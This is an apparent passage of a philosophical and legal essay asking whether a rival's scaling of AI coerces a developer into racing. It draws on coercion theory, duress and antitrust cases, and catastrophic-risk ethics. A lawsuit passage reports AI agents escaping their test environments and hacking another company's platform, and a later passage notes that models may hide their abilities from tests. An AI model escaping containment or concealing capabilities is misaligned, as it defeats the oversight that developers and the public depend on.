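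A robber's victim complies by handing over her money. When Castor skips its tests, it gives Rigel nothing that Rigel asked for or wanted, so it is odd to call the racing compliance. This is good evidence, though not proof, that Rigel made no threat. In the handout's variation on one of Nozick's stranger examples, a gunman demands money after betting that his victim will refuse. He hopes she will refuse, and he will kill her if she does. If she pays, he has still coerced her. Because of such cases, Nozick stopped requiring that the coercer want the victim to comply, and asked instead whether the coercer chose the penalty partly to make refusal worse, as the gunman did and Rigel did not.

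A rich rival might also want Castor to race, because Castor will run out of money first. Even if Castor does race, the rival has made no threat, because it has set no penalty for staying out.

Castor may also be wrong about what it would lose by holding back. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) distinguishes the fact that many people are building AI very fast from the claim that doing so is in each builder's selfish interest. Grace compares the developers to cities that hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. If that comparison is right, some of the pressure on Castor comes from its own belief that the race is worth winning. A mistaken belief would not rule out coercion, because a robber with an unloaded gun can coerce someone who thinks it is loaded. But the robber wants his victim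 to hold that belief and uses it to get her money, whereas Rigel, if anything, would be better off if Castor thought the race less worth winning.

### Dangers and conditional threats

People may be right to call a rival's AI programme a threat in the sense that a rising river is a threat to a town. This kind of threat is a danger that exists whether or not anyone says anything. A robber makes a different kind of threat when he declares that he will do harm unless someone complies. A rival that is merely dangerous has not made that kind of threat.

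The two senses of "threat" are easy to confuse. Suppose Cardia's defence minister tells parliament that Rovia's AI programme is a threat. Most members agree, because stronger models could help Rovia's armed forces. The minister then says that Cardia suspended outside testing under threat, and that nobody should blame a country for what it does under threat. Information about Rovia's data centres could support the claim that its programme is dangerous, but the plea for leniency depends on Rovia having demanded something, which that information can't establish.

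Almost anything can be a threat to something if "threat" means a danger. According to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026), Donald Trump saw "a threat to America's lead over China" when some of the most powerful American AI developers proposed going slower to allow more time to make their systems safe. But the developers had not told Trump that they would harm anyone who refused.

Some declarations of harm are also not conditional threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples "I'm going to kill you" and "If it rains tomorrow, I'll kill you." Either might terrify the listener, but neither gives her a way to avoid being killed, so the speaker cannot use them to make her do anything in particular. Similarly, if Rigel announces that it will train a model ten times larger next year, the announcement may frighten Castor's investors, but it includes no demand that Castor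 could meet to prevent the training.

### Warnings

A warning, like a threat, can tell the listener how to avoid harm. "One more step, and you are dead!" is a threat if the speaker means to shoot, and a warning if he has noticed a loose rock hanging over the path. The difference is harder to see when the speaker controls the harm. Nozick discussed an employer who tells workers that the plant will close if they vote for a union. If the employer would rather stay in business and commits to closing just to frighten them, this is a threat. If he would prefer to close a unionised plant and wants them to know, it is a warning.

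The disputed case is an employer who really would close the plant if the union won, but says so to influence the vote. Nozick was inclined to call this a warning, because the employer did not decide on the closure to make voting for the union worse. The handout's comparison is with a teacher who tells a lazy student that he will fail, hoping to make him work, but who would have failed him anyway. The distinction between warnings and threats seems right for the teacher, though critics may think it unstable, since both speakers are trying to change what someone does.

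Rigel might tell Castor, "If you spend four months testing, we'll have your customers by the time you finish." This is a warning if Rigel has already fixed its release date for commercial reasons, even if it enjoys delivering the message. The same words are a threat if Rigel had planned an autumn release and moves it to June to punish Castor for testing.

American labour law uses a similar distinction. In NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co. (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer may predict a union's effects if the prediction rests on objective facts and concerns consequences beyond the employer's control. An employer may also report a decision already made to close the plant. But an employer who implies that he may act on his own initiative, for reasons unrelated to economic necessity, is threatening retaliation. One company in the case had told its workers that its finances were precarious,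 that the "strike-happy" union would probably have to strike, and that a strike would probably shut the plant. The Court accepted the labour board's finding that this was a threat, noting that the union had not yet demanded anything and that the company admitted it had no basis for blaming unions for other closures in the area.

The Court stressed that workers depend on their employer and so pick up hints that a more disinterested listener might dismiss. Castor doesn't usually depend on Rigel in this way. If Castor rented its computing power from Rigel, it would be dependent, and a vague remark about next year's contracts might reasonably worry it.

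### Unspoken demands and public boasts

Castor can fairly reply that coercers often leave their demands unspoken. If a man shows a shopkeeper his gun and looks at the till, the shopkeeper knows to hand over the money. But when Rigel is only scaling up its AI, Castor doesn't know what it is supposed to do. Castor's directors could ask themselves what they would have to do to make Rigel stop. If nothing would, Rigel hasn't made even an unspoken demand.

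Companies sometimes send each other conditional messages in public. The FTC (2006), a US competition regulator, brought a complaint against Valassis, which published the coupon booklets that come with newspapers. Valassis had one competitor, News America, and prices had fallen by nearly 20 percent in three years as the two fought over customers. In mid-2004, according to the complaint, Valassis executives decided to let News America know that they would stop pursuing its customers if it stopped pursuing theirs. On a conference call with investors that July, Valassis proposed going back to $6.00 per page for every thousand booklets and said the price war would resume if News America competed for its customers. Companies do not ordinarily give investors terms this exact, and Valassis had little reason to state them unless it expected News America to be listening.

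The FTC treated the call as an invitation to collude, not as coercion, but the case is useful because it shows what plain scaling lacks. Valassis said what News America should do and how Valassis would respond if it did or didn't. An AI executive could send such a message from a conference stage, but most talks about next year's models don't include one.

A boast is a more difficult case. Suppose Rigel's chief executive tells an audience that Rigel's lead is now unbeatable, hoping that Castor will give up or sell itself to Rigel. Rigel is trying to change Castor's behaviour, and the boast might work even if it is false, but it is at most a discouraging prediction if Rigel would build the same models whatever Castor did. Now suppose Rigel builds an enormous data centre that it doesn't need, and lets Castor know that it will use the centre to give away rival products for as long as Castor stays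 in business. Rigel has then arranged a penalty for competing, and if Castor sold itself to escape that penalty, it could plausibly complain that it acted under a threat.

If Castor raced, Rigel would not have coerced it into racing, because the boast was meant to make Castor quit and had the opposite effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers agree with Nozick that coercion has to succeed, so a robber whose victim walks away has only attempted it. A minority, including Grant Lamond, think that what matters is the coercer's technique, which can be coercion even when it fails. They could say that Rigel coerced Castor, or tried to, but not that it coerced Castor into racing.

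Castor's last reply is that coercion need not aim at any specific act, since a prison keeps its inmates from doing thousands of things that nobody has listed. Nozick raised a related question and left it open. He asked whether a coercer who demands something that the victim can do in only two ways also coerces her into the way she picks. If Rigel had demanded a joint release in June, and Castor could meet that date only by skipping its tests or dismissing half its staff, Castor might say that Rigel coerced it into skipping the tests, although Rigel never mentioned them. But in plain scaling, Rigel has not coerced Castor into any initial act from which this argument could begin. The prison case also differs because the governor intends to confine the inmates, whereas Rigel would not mind if Castor tested its models for ten years.

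### Evidence of a demand

The clearest evidence would be a message like Rigel's letter about the joint training run, which combined an offer to share the model with a threat to give away what Castor sold. Philosophers call this combination a "throffer". The encyclopedia counts throffers as threats because the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than what would normally happen. On Wertheimer's account, Castor's claim of coercion would still have to pass the wrongfulness test.

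Without a letter, Castor would need evidence of what Rigel would have done if Castor had complied. Board papers with one release schedule if Castor co-operated and a faster, loss-making one if it refused would suggest that Rigel had attached a penalty to refusal. Papers showing that Rigel had set its budget and booked its computing power before it considered Castor would suggest that it was simply expanding its development. Rigel's spending alone cannot settle the matter, because a company may buy the same chips whether it wants to sell a better model or frighten a competitor.

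If Rigel made a demand, Castor's own records should also show it. The minutes of the meeting at which Castor dropped its tests should mention the demand, or at least record that someone feared what Rigel would do if Castor refused. A press statement written after the model has caused an accident is much weaker evidence, because by then Castor has a reason to blame somebody else. The demand must also match what Castor did. An email in which Rigel told Castor to leave the market or face a price war would prove a threat, but it would not explain why Castor stayed in the market and cut its tests.

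## Checking whether a lawful act can be wrongful to threaten

Suppose Castor has a contract to buy 100,000 of next year's best AI chips, and the chief executive of its rival Rigel writes, "Sell us your chip contract, or we release our model free." The letter can prove that Rigel made a demand, but not that it did anything wrong, because a company may lawfully give its product away and ask to buy a contract. To pass the wrongfulness test, Castor needs some other reason why Rigel may not threaten to do something lawful.

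### Why losing to a competitor is usually no wrong

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument that people may harm their competitors by winning. In *On Liberty* (1859), he wrote that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's wasted effort and disappointment, but that society recognises "no right, either legal or moral" for the losers to be spared this suffering. Mill thought mankind was better off when people pursued their aims undeterred by it, and that society should intervene only when the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

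Mill's argument rests on the general interest, so it is weaker where competition harms the public. Someone who thinks an AI race endangers everyone can accept his reasoning and still want to restrict the race. Mill treated trade as a social act and discussed public controls on adulterated goods and dangerous workplaces. But a good case for regulating Rigel would not show that Rigel owes anything to Castor in particular.

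Three decades later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reached a similar conclusion about much harsher competition. A group of shipping lines in the China tea trade gave a 5 percent rebate to merchants who shipped only with the group. In 1885 the Mogul Steamship Company, an outsider, sent ships to Hankow to load tea. The group sent extra ships to compete for the same cargoes and cut its rates until Mogul could not carry tea at a profit. It also threatened to dismiss local agents who worked for Mogul and to withhold the rebate from merchants who used Mogul's ships.

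Mogul sued for conspiracy, but in Mogul Steamship v McGregor, Gow (1892) the Lords held that it had no claim for its losses because the group had acted to protect and extend its own trade and had used no unlawful means. Lord Justice Bowen had said in the court below that telling traders to compete but never to harm other traders would be "a strange and impossible counsel of perfection".

The decision weakens Castor's position, because the shipping lines did more than compete and still won. They attached penalties to dealing with Mogul and announced them in advance. But modern competition law forbids many agreements of this kind, so the case is not a guide to what is lawful today. Mogul was also seeking damages, not release from a contract. A court might let Rigel take all of Castor's customers and still refuse to let it keep a contract it obtained by threatening to take them.

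Not every court protects a business that competes only out of malice. In Tuttle v Buck (1909), a Minnesota barber alleged that a rich banker had opened a rival barbershop purely to ruin him. The state's supreme court let the claim proceed, reasoning that a man is not really competing if he runs a shop at a loss solely to drive someone else out and then close it. Castor could cite this case if Rigel wanted only to ruin Castor, but Rigel wants chips, which is an ordinary commercial aim.

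### Blackmail

Blackmail is the usual counterexample to the idea that people may threaten to do anything they may do. A neighbour may tell a woman's husband about her affair and may ask her for a loan, but may not ask her for money in return for silence. Philosophers call this the paradox of blackmail, because two permissible acts seem to become a serious crime when combined.

Under England's Theft Act 1968, a demand backed by menaces is blackmail unless the person making it believes that there are reasonable grounds for the demand and that menaces are a proper way to reinforce it. A threat to disclose something can therefore be blackmail even if the disclosure itself would be lawful. In United States v Jackson (1999), a federal appeals court looked for a connection between the threat and a claim of right. A club may threaten to post the names of members who have not paid their dues, because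 they owe the dues. A neighbour who threatens to reveal a woman's affair unless she pays has no claim to her money, and the affair has nothing to do with it.

Most lawful threats are harmless, however, and business would be impossible without them. *Economic duress as contextual disqualification* (Kiener and Patterson, 2026) discusses a pair of cases by the philosopher Tom Dougherty. In both, a man called Uncool wants to get into the VIP area of a struggling nightclub. In one he threatens to stop coming, and in the other he threatens to spread false rumours. Either would cost the club $1,000, and either way the owner lets him in. The pressure is the same, but only the threat to spread rumours invalidates the owner's consent. Kiener and Patterson suggest that Uncool is free to stay away, and that he does nothing wrong by using his custom as a bargaining chip. A blackmailer is also free to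 do what he threatens, but it is wrong for him to use it as a bargaining chip.

Rigel might pass on both counts. Suppose it has too few chips to run its model for paying customers. Its best plan may be to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others can run it on their own machines and Rigel can earn money from advice and support. The demand and the threat are then connected, because Rigel would sell access if it had the chips and publish the model if it didn't. If Rigel already has more chips than it can use, the free release looks much more like a way to apply pressure.

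### Duress by lawful acts

Contract law offers the most developed answer to Castor's question, because judges have had to decide which lawful threats allow the victim to cancel a contract. Wertheimer drew his two tests from the decisions of American courts. As Kiener and Patterson explain, these courts do not count hard bargaining or market pressure as duress. English courts apply similar requirements but have been more reluctant to find a lawful threat improper.

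In CTN Cash and Carry v Gallaher (1994), a tobacco company delivered £17,000 worth of cigarettes to the wrong warehouse, and robbers stole them before the company could move them. The company wrongly but honestly believed that the wholesaler, CTN, still had to pay. It threatened to stop giving CTN credit in future, which it was entitled to do. CTN paid, then sued to get the money back, and lost in the Court of Appeal. Lord Justice Steyn accepted that a lawful threat might sometimes amount to duress, but he thought it would rarely do so between two trading companies when the one making the demand honestly believed it was owed the money. He feared that a broader rule would make it unclear which business settlements were final.

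The UK Supreme Court considered this question in Pakistan International Airlines v Times Travel (2021). Times Travel was a small family business that earned almost all its income from selling the airline's tickets. Many agents believed the airline owed them unpaid commission. In 2012 the airline lawfully ended the agents' contracts, cut Times Travel's allocation from 300 tickets to 60, and offered it a new contract only if it gave up its past claims. Times Travel signed because it would otherwise have gone out of business.

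All five judges agreed that lawful-act duress exists, but they ruled against Times Travel. The agency had to show that the threat was illegitimate, that the threat caused it to sign, and that it had no reasonable alternative, and it failed to show the first. Lord Hodge, for the majority, identified two situations in which English courts had found a lawful threat illegitimate. In one, somebody exploits what they know about a crime committed by the person threatened or a close relative, for example by threatening to report a son's forgery unless his father pays. In the other, somebody who faces a legal claim uses improper means to put the claimant in a weak position and then makes the claimant drop the claim.

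Borrelli v Ting (2010) is an example of the second. The liquidators of a collapsed Hong Kong company needed shareholders to approve a rescue plan before a deadline. The company's former chairman, whom the liquidators were investigating, blocked the plan until they promised not to sue him. Voting against a plan is lawful, but he had used forged documents and false evidence to make his opposition effective. The Privy Council set the promise aside.

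Lord Burrows, the fifth judge in Times Travel, would have found the threat illegitimate if the airline had deliberately made the agency more vulnerable and had not genuinely believed that it could resist the claims for commission. The majority rejected this kind of bad faith as a general test, partly because English law has no general duty to bargain in good faith. The airline's threat was legitimate even under Lord Burrows's test, because the trial judge had not found that the airline disbelieved its own case.

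English judges have stayed cautious since. In Law Debenture Trust Corporation v Ukraine (2023), the Supreme Court considered Ukraine's claim that Russian pressure had forced it to borrow $3 billion from Russia. The court held that Russia's trade restrictions could not count as duress, but it allowed Ukraine's argument about alleged threats of violence to go to trial.

American law gives Castor more support. Section 176 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts has two lists of improper threats. The first includes threats to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as trespass), threats of criminal prosecution, bad-faith threats to sue, and threats that break a duty of good faith under an existing contract. These threats are improper whether or not the resulting bargain is fair.

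The second list covers many threats that are otherwise lawful, but it applies only if the resulting exchange is on unfair terms. A threat is then improper in any of three situations:

- The threatened act would harm the recipient without significantly benefiting the person who makes the threat.
- Earlier unfair dealing by that person has made the threat much more effective.
- The threat is otherwise a use of power for illegitimate ends.

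The commentary gives the example of a municipal water company that refuses to supply a developer unless he pays far more than similar customers do.

### White's account of the wrong

The legal rules help sort cases, but they don't explain why threatening to do something permissible could wrong anybody. *On the Moral Objection to Coercion* (White 2017) offers an explanation that covers both the robber and the blackmailer. It starts from the idea that adults are responsible for making sure their own conduct is acceptable. A robber who says "your wallet or your life" refuses this responsibility and leaves it to her victim. Whether she commits murder now depends on what he does with his wallet, so he has to manage her conduct as well as his own.

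The mugger would still be chiefly to blame if she fired. White argues that the victim should not have to treat preventing a murder as part of deciding what to do with his money. Making him do so wrongs him even if she never fires or is bluffing. Haksar's explanation is that it is wrong to be ready to do wrong. White thinks this cannot account for bluffs, because a bluffing mugger isn't ready to shoot, yet her victim has much the same complaint as the victim of a mugger who means it.

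White also explains why a warning differs from a threat. If a friend warns a man that Ralph punches people who mention his nose, the man has to take Ralph's temper into account. But the friend has not refused any responsibility of his own, whereas Ralph would be refusing one if he made the threat himself.

White agrees with the inheritance view about threats of wrongful acts. A boss may threaten to fire an employee who doesn't finish his reports, but she may not threaten to slash his tyres, even if he would rather lose the tyres than the job. But White thinks a threat can be wrong even when the threatened act isn't. Suppose an author threatens to burn the only copy of his book unless a friend goes on a date with him. He may burn his own book, but the threat is wrong because burning it would be foolish and he makes her responsible for stopping him.

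White's treatment of blackmail is the most useful part for Castor. Suppose Red knows that Gold is having an affair, and suppose it would be permissible for him to tell her spouse. Telling would cause a lot of pain, so Red ought to decide based on whether the reasons for telling justify that pain. If he demands money for his silence, the decision depends instead on whether Gold thinks his silence is worth the price. If he demands that Gold confess to her spouse, he may still be taking the decision seriously, and White finds this much less objectionable.

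It is hard to know which decisions require this kind of moral attention. White contrasts acts that are permissible only on a balance of moral considerations with acts that are innocuous. A price cut looks innocuous, but it can close a factory and put a town out of work. If every such harm counted, a shop that told a competitor "match our price or lose your customers" would wrong that competitor, which is hard to believe. If, as Mill argues, competitors have no moral right to be spared commercial loss, Rigel need not give Castor's lost sales the moral attention that White's blackmailer should give the damage to a marriage. Mill's argument does not cover harm to people outside the market.

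### The chip contract

Rigel's letter could therefore be ordinary bargaining or a wrongful threat, depending on facts that are not in the letter. The verdicts below are the most likely, assuming Rigel is offering an unfairly low price and Castor has no reasonable alternative.

| Facts behind the letter | English law | Restatement | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigel lacks the chips to serve paying customers, so a free release is its next-best plan | No duress | Probably proper, since Rigel benefits from the release | No wrong |
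| Rigel would lose money by the release and would do it only to punish Castor | Probably no duress | Improper | Unclear |
| Rigel used forged documents to frighten off Castor's lenders, which left Castor unable to survive a price war | Possibly duress | Improper | Unclear, because the forgery is a separate wrong |
| The free model would help criminals to attack hospitals, and Rigel would release it only if Castor refused | Probably no duress | Possibly improper, as a use of power for illegitimate ends | Wrongful |

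On White's account, it is unclear whether threatening the loss-making release is wrongful, because the case only partly resembles the burning of the manuscript. Rigel would be acting against its own interests, but Castor gives in because it fears for its own revenue, not to protect Rigel from folly. The Restatement deals with this case more directly, by considering whether the threatened act would significantly benefit Rigel.

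White's account makes the biggest difference when the model is dangerous. Rigel could be justified in publishing it, perhaps because defenders would benefit more than criminals, but it should decide by weighing those effects. Instead, it is making the decision depend on a chip contract. If Castor refuses to sell, it has to live with having failed to prevent the release, although it had no part in building the model. Castor can reasonably complain about this without proving that the release itself would wrong anyone.

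But on White's account the wrong may lie entirely in making the threat, so this isn't quite the complaint that the wrongfulness test requires. A strict moralizer could agree that Rigel treated Castor badly and still deny that Rigel coerced Castor. A more flexible moralizer could follow Wertheimer's use of contract law and accept that some lawful threats are wrongful because of how the threatener uses them.

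On either view, scaling while making a demand is usually hard bargaining. Castor has no right to a market without free models, just as Mogul had no right to profitable tea cargoes. The same goes for Rigel's letter about a joint training run, since Rigel could train a model alone and give it away without violating Castor's rights. To show coercion, Castor needs evidence of something more, such as a release that makes sense only as a punishment, earlier trickery, or indifference to a serious danger.

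### Two lawsuits about whether the conduct is lawful

Rigel's position is much weaker if it cannot lawfully build or release the model. In autumn 2026, two groups of plaintiffs sued leading American developers. One group wants a court to stop frontier development, and the other says the developers broke the law by agreeing to slow it down.

Four nonprofits brought the first case on 12 November in San Francisco Superior Court, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with an incident in July, when hundreds of AI agents escaped their test environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. The plaintiffs argue that the developers do not fully understand their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent further harm. They rely heavily on warnings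 from the companies' own executives, including Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits challenge five practices. Two concern development, namely letting AI systems improve themselves and building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three concern deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, which means harming the community's health or comfort.

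California's Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice can be unfair even if no other statute forbids it, so the nonprofits might win without finding a specific ban on training large models. But when one business sues another, the California Supreme Court reads "unfair" more narrowly. In Cel-Tech v Los Angeles Cellular (1999), it required a threat to competition itself, which it stressed is different from harm to a competitor. So even this broad law does not generally protect Castor from harm caused by Rigel's success.

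No court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims by 13 November, and no defendant had filed a response. A related request by Florida was also pending. In a suit over the safety of ChatGPT, the state had asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight.

A victory for the nonprofits could change whether Rigel's letter counts as an improper threat. Public nuisance is a tort, so if a court held that releasing a model like Rigel's would be a public nuisance, Rigel would be threatening to commit a tort. Such a threat is improper under the Restatement's first list, whatever price Rigel offered for the chips. But the ruling would probably restrict Castor too, since Castor builds similar models. It also wouldn't help Castor if Rigel simply scaled up its models, because even an unlawful training run involves no demand.

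The second lawsuit was filed earlier, on 18 September, when four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs say the companies reached an illegal agreement largely on 12 September, the day that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. The plaintiffs argue that subscribers get less for their money if the companies agree to make slower progress than they would under competition. They want to represent paying users across the country.

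The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs must first show that there was an agreement. In Bell Atlantic v Twombly (2007), the US Supreme Court held that alleging similar behavior by competitors is not enough. Four executives who praise the same idea in public may not have agreed to anything. If there was an agreement, the companies could not defend it simply by arguing that slower progress is safer. In National Society of Professional Engineers v United States (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety, and said that this argument should be made to Congress.

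Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, whereas Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. The plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. As of 3 October, the case was still at the complaint stage and the court had not certified a class (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

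Both groups of plaintiffs could win, because a court can order companies to stop doing something even when the law bars them from agreeing among themselves to stop. A win for the subscribers would not mean that the law forces Castor to race, because antitrust law restricts agreements, and a developer that decides by itself to spend four more months on testing has not made one.

The antitrust case matters more for what Rigel may demand. Suppose Rigel writes, "Agree with us to hold back your next model until 2028, or we release ours free." Rigel may still be free to release its model, but it would be using that freedom to push Castor into an agreement that could be illegal. Castor would have a better argument than it has about the chips, since joining a cartel, unlike selling a chip contract, is not an ordinary transaction.

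## Checking whether catastrophic risk makes scaling a wrong to the rival

Rigel rarely wrongs Castor by taking its customers. But if Rigel's next model could kill people, Castor can object to the danger instead, and almost every moral theory limits how much danger one person may impose on another. This is Castor's strongest argument that lawful scaling is wrongful.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares AI developers to a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge just as it begins to lift. The driver asks the family in the back seat whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car, so the family says no. A developer that releases a powerful model offers people a much larger benefit. But it may be risking billions of lives, nobody knows the probability, and it asks hardly anyone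 for permission.

### How much danger one company adds

Estimates of the danger vary widely. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38 percent of respondents to a 2023 survey of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models gave a median answer of 10 percent to a similar question. The models' answers varied far less than those of human experts, but the models were probably trained on much of the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence.

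These figures describe AI as a whole, but Castor needs to know how much danger Rigel adds. If the total risk were 10 percent and came equally from fifty models, each would add about 0.2 percent. That would still be an enormous risk for one product, but anyone who quoted the full 10 percent against Rigel would be blaming it for every company's models, including Castor's.

### When imposing a risk wrongs someone

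The simplest way to judge a risk is by its expected harm, the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Häggström supposes that a new model has a one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. That comes to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product.

Yet he doesn't condemn the release on this ground alone, because multiplying a tiny probability by a vast loss can give strange results. One conservative estimate is that 10 quadrillion people might live in the future. If we count them too, the expected loss from the same risk is 10 billion lives. On larger estimates, which include people in other galaxies, the expected loss from crossing a street could be trillions of lives, because crossing has some tiny chance of eventually leading to catastrophe.

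Expected harm also ignores how a risk is spread among people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes a choice between exposing one person to a 90 percent chance of death and exposing each of a hundred people to a 1 percent chance. Anyone who only minimises expected deaths must choose the 90 percent chance, because 0.9 is less than 1, though this seems unfair to the one person. Castor has a different problem with the method, which is that a total of expected deaths might show that Rigel should not release its model without showing that Rigel wrongs anyone in particular.

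A theory of rights can identify the victims. If people have a right not to be killed, perhaps they also have a right not to be put at greater risk of death. Nozick asked how small an increase in probability would violate such a right. Any threshold is hard to defend, since stealing even a pin violates someone's property rights. But if every increase counted, driving through an inhabited town would violate the residents' rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people have only a prima facie right against exposure to risk, which good enough reasons can override.

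Steigleder (2012) argues more specifically in *Risk and Rights* that everyone has a right not to be exposed to a risk of serious harm without sufficient reason, but also a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. People must be free to impose some risks, such as those of ordinary driving, because a general ban would restrict their freedom too much. Training a model that might kill everyone is surely different, since a ban would barely change most people's daily lives. Rigel therefore needs a sufficient reason to impose that risk.

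Steigleder discusses the legal philosopher Stephen Perry, who argues that imposing a risk can violate rights even though a risk is not itself a harm. Suppose a quarter of the workers who breathe a certain toxin will fall ill. Each worker either is susceptible or isn't, and the 25 percent figure only reflects our ignorance of which workers are. Claire Finkelstein disagrees and counts the exposure itself as a harm. Perry thinks imposing the risk can violate rights because people have an interest in the security of their lives as well as in staying alive. On this view, Rigel could violate a right even if nothing goes wrong. Castor needs some view of this kind, because if only the catastrophe violated rights, nobody could complain until it happened, and an extinction would leave no one to complain.

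Contractualists, many of whom follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allows an act. James Lenman's *Contractualism and risk imposition* (2008) suggests that this approach is well suited to explaining why people can reasonably accept a risk of some harms that nobody may inflict on them directly. For example, we accept that ambulances drive fast, although they sometimes hit pedestrians, because fast ambulances probably make each of us safer overall.

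A principle that let companies impose a one in a million risk of death for the sake of much better medicine might be acceptable for similar reasons. But a principle that let them impose a 1 percent risk to release a model four months early would be unacceptable, because each person's objection to a 1 percent chance of dying along with everyone they know is far stronger than a company's objection to waiting. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that people often treat compensation as part of what justifies a useful but risky activity. The company could not promise compensation for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

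The taxi passengers could refuse, and so can a medical patient, who gives informed consent when she understands an operation and agrees to it. Her refusal doesn't prevent anyone else's treatment. Häggström explains why informed consent can't simply be carried over to a technology, such as AI, that affects everybody. If each person has a veto, a single refusal stops the project, so almost no large project could go ahead. If nobody has a veto, some people bear the risk without having agreed to it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call this informed consent, because individuals can't opt out.

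Häggström asks for collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and the voters are well informed. He later said in *Full speed ahead!* that developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. This is a reasonable standard, although no existing institution could hold such a vote, and an American election would not count as consent by people in other countries. Neither Rigel nor Castor has come close to meeting it.

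### The developers' defence

Developers can answer that they do have sufficient reasons. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the boldest case from the benefits. He compares building AI far more capable than people to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die soon. About 170,000 people die every day, and such AI might cure most of what kills them. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if their bodies stopped ageing. If x is the chance that launching the AI kills everyone, then launching it raises life expectancy whenever

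(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33 percent.

The formula compares launching now with never launching, but Rigel could also launch later. In Bostrom's fuller models, it is often best to wait, sometimes for several years, when the initial risk is high and safety research is making progress. If Rigel's model could prevent all 170,000 daily deaths, a four-month delay for testing would allow about 20 million preventable deaths, or 0.25 percent of the world's population. The tests would still save lives overall if they cut the risk of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. A single model is unlikely to prevent every death, so the delay would probably allow far fewer preventable deaths.

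Heart patients also choose whether to have surgery, and Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. The omission is serious because the formula is based only on average life expectancy. It would also justify killing nine people in ten so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, since the average would rise from 40 years to 140. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) raises a related worry that utilitarians at AI companies might accept a risk of human extinction for the sake of vast numbers of happy AIs. It concludes that a small group should not gamble with the future of civilisation.

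In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the risk from building AI depends on how developers train, test and safeguard their models, and that good choices can make it very small. He denies that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. A careful company can also reduce the danger from other companies' models, because those companies can adopt its safety methods and may copy its practices to compete for staff. He adds that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

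Amodei is surely right that the probability of catastrophe isn't fixed, so Castor can't condemn Rigel merely for training a large model. But developers need to know how safe their models are, and Häggström doubts that they can find this out with current tests. No finite set of tests covers every situation, a capable model may hide its abilities, and even testing a model exposes staff to it. He therefore thinks developers should have to prove that the risk is small before they release anything.

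The point about authoritarian states has a different weakness, because racing them may itself increase the danger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that striving to be first could lead all sides to cut back on safety. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

If the developers' defence succeeds, Rigel has a sufficient reason to impose the risk and wrongs nobody by doing so, and Castor's argument from danger fails.

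### Who can complain, and about what

If the defence fails, then on Steigleder's view Rigel wrongs everyone it endangers. This includes Castor's engineers, but also a fisherman in Peru who has never used a chatbot and has the same right to life as they do. Castor itself has property and contracts but no life, so it has no such right.

*Ethical risk for AI* (2025) distinguishes the people who decide about a risk, those who benefit from it and those exposed to it, and examines whether some people have no say in decisions that harm them. The fisherman is exposed to both companies' models and has no say over either. Castor's directors have no say over Rigel's model, but they make the same kind of decision for the fisherman, so his complaint is much clearer than theirs.

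Castor could still have been coerced by a danger to other people, as the bank clerk was when the robber threatened a customer. But Castor would have to show that it raced because of that danger, and it probably raced because it was losing sales.

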